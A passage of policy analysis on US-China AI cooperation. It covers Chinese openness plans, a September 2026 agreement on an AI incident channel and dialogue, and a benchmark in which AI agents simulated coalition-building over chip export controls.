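China offers more sharing, but mostly of finished technology. Its 2025 plan calls for open-source communities across borders, common technical documentation and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources, a term that leaves room to withhold anything of military value. According to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, Beijing has said it is prepared to share advances with other countries, particularly poorer ones. In July 2026 the chair's statement from its annual AI conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial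 Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A country that is behind has good reasons to favour openness, because it has more to learn and fewer secrets to lose, and it may win friends among countries even further behind.

After the September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Reuters reported the announcement. The next exchange is due by November. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement and argued that controlling AI needs time more than chips or money. Its proposal was about slowing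 down, and it left each country with its own programmes.

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyse policy, assigned AI agents to play 13 governments, companies and groups involved in the 2022 American controls on chip exports. The agents chose their own partners and formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. The supplier states joined the Western side.

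When the rules made every agent include a rival, cross-bloc coalitions formed in 37 of 72 cases. The agents settled on limited exchanges: a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade freely, a joint research fund for older chip designs, market access in return for an end to retaliation, and computing power in return for safety commitments. They never traded frontier technology. Because the agents worked from each actor's documented record, they were likely to repeat positions that governments had already taken, and a real crisis might change those positions. But the deals resemble the narrow obligations that Friedman recommends as a start, which either side can reverse, and none would require the two governments to agree on who is winning.
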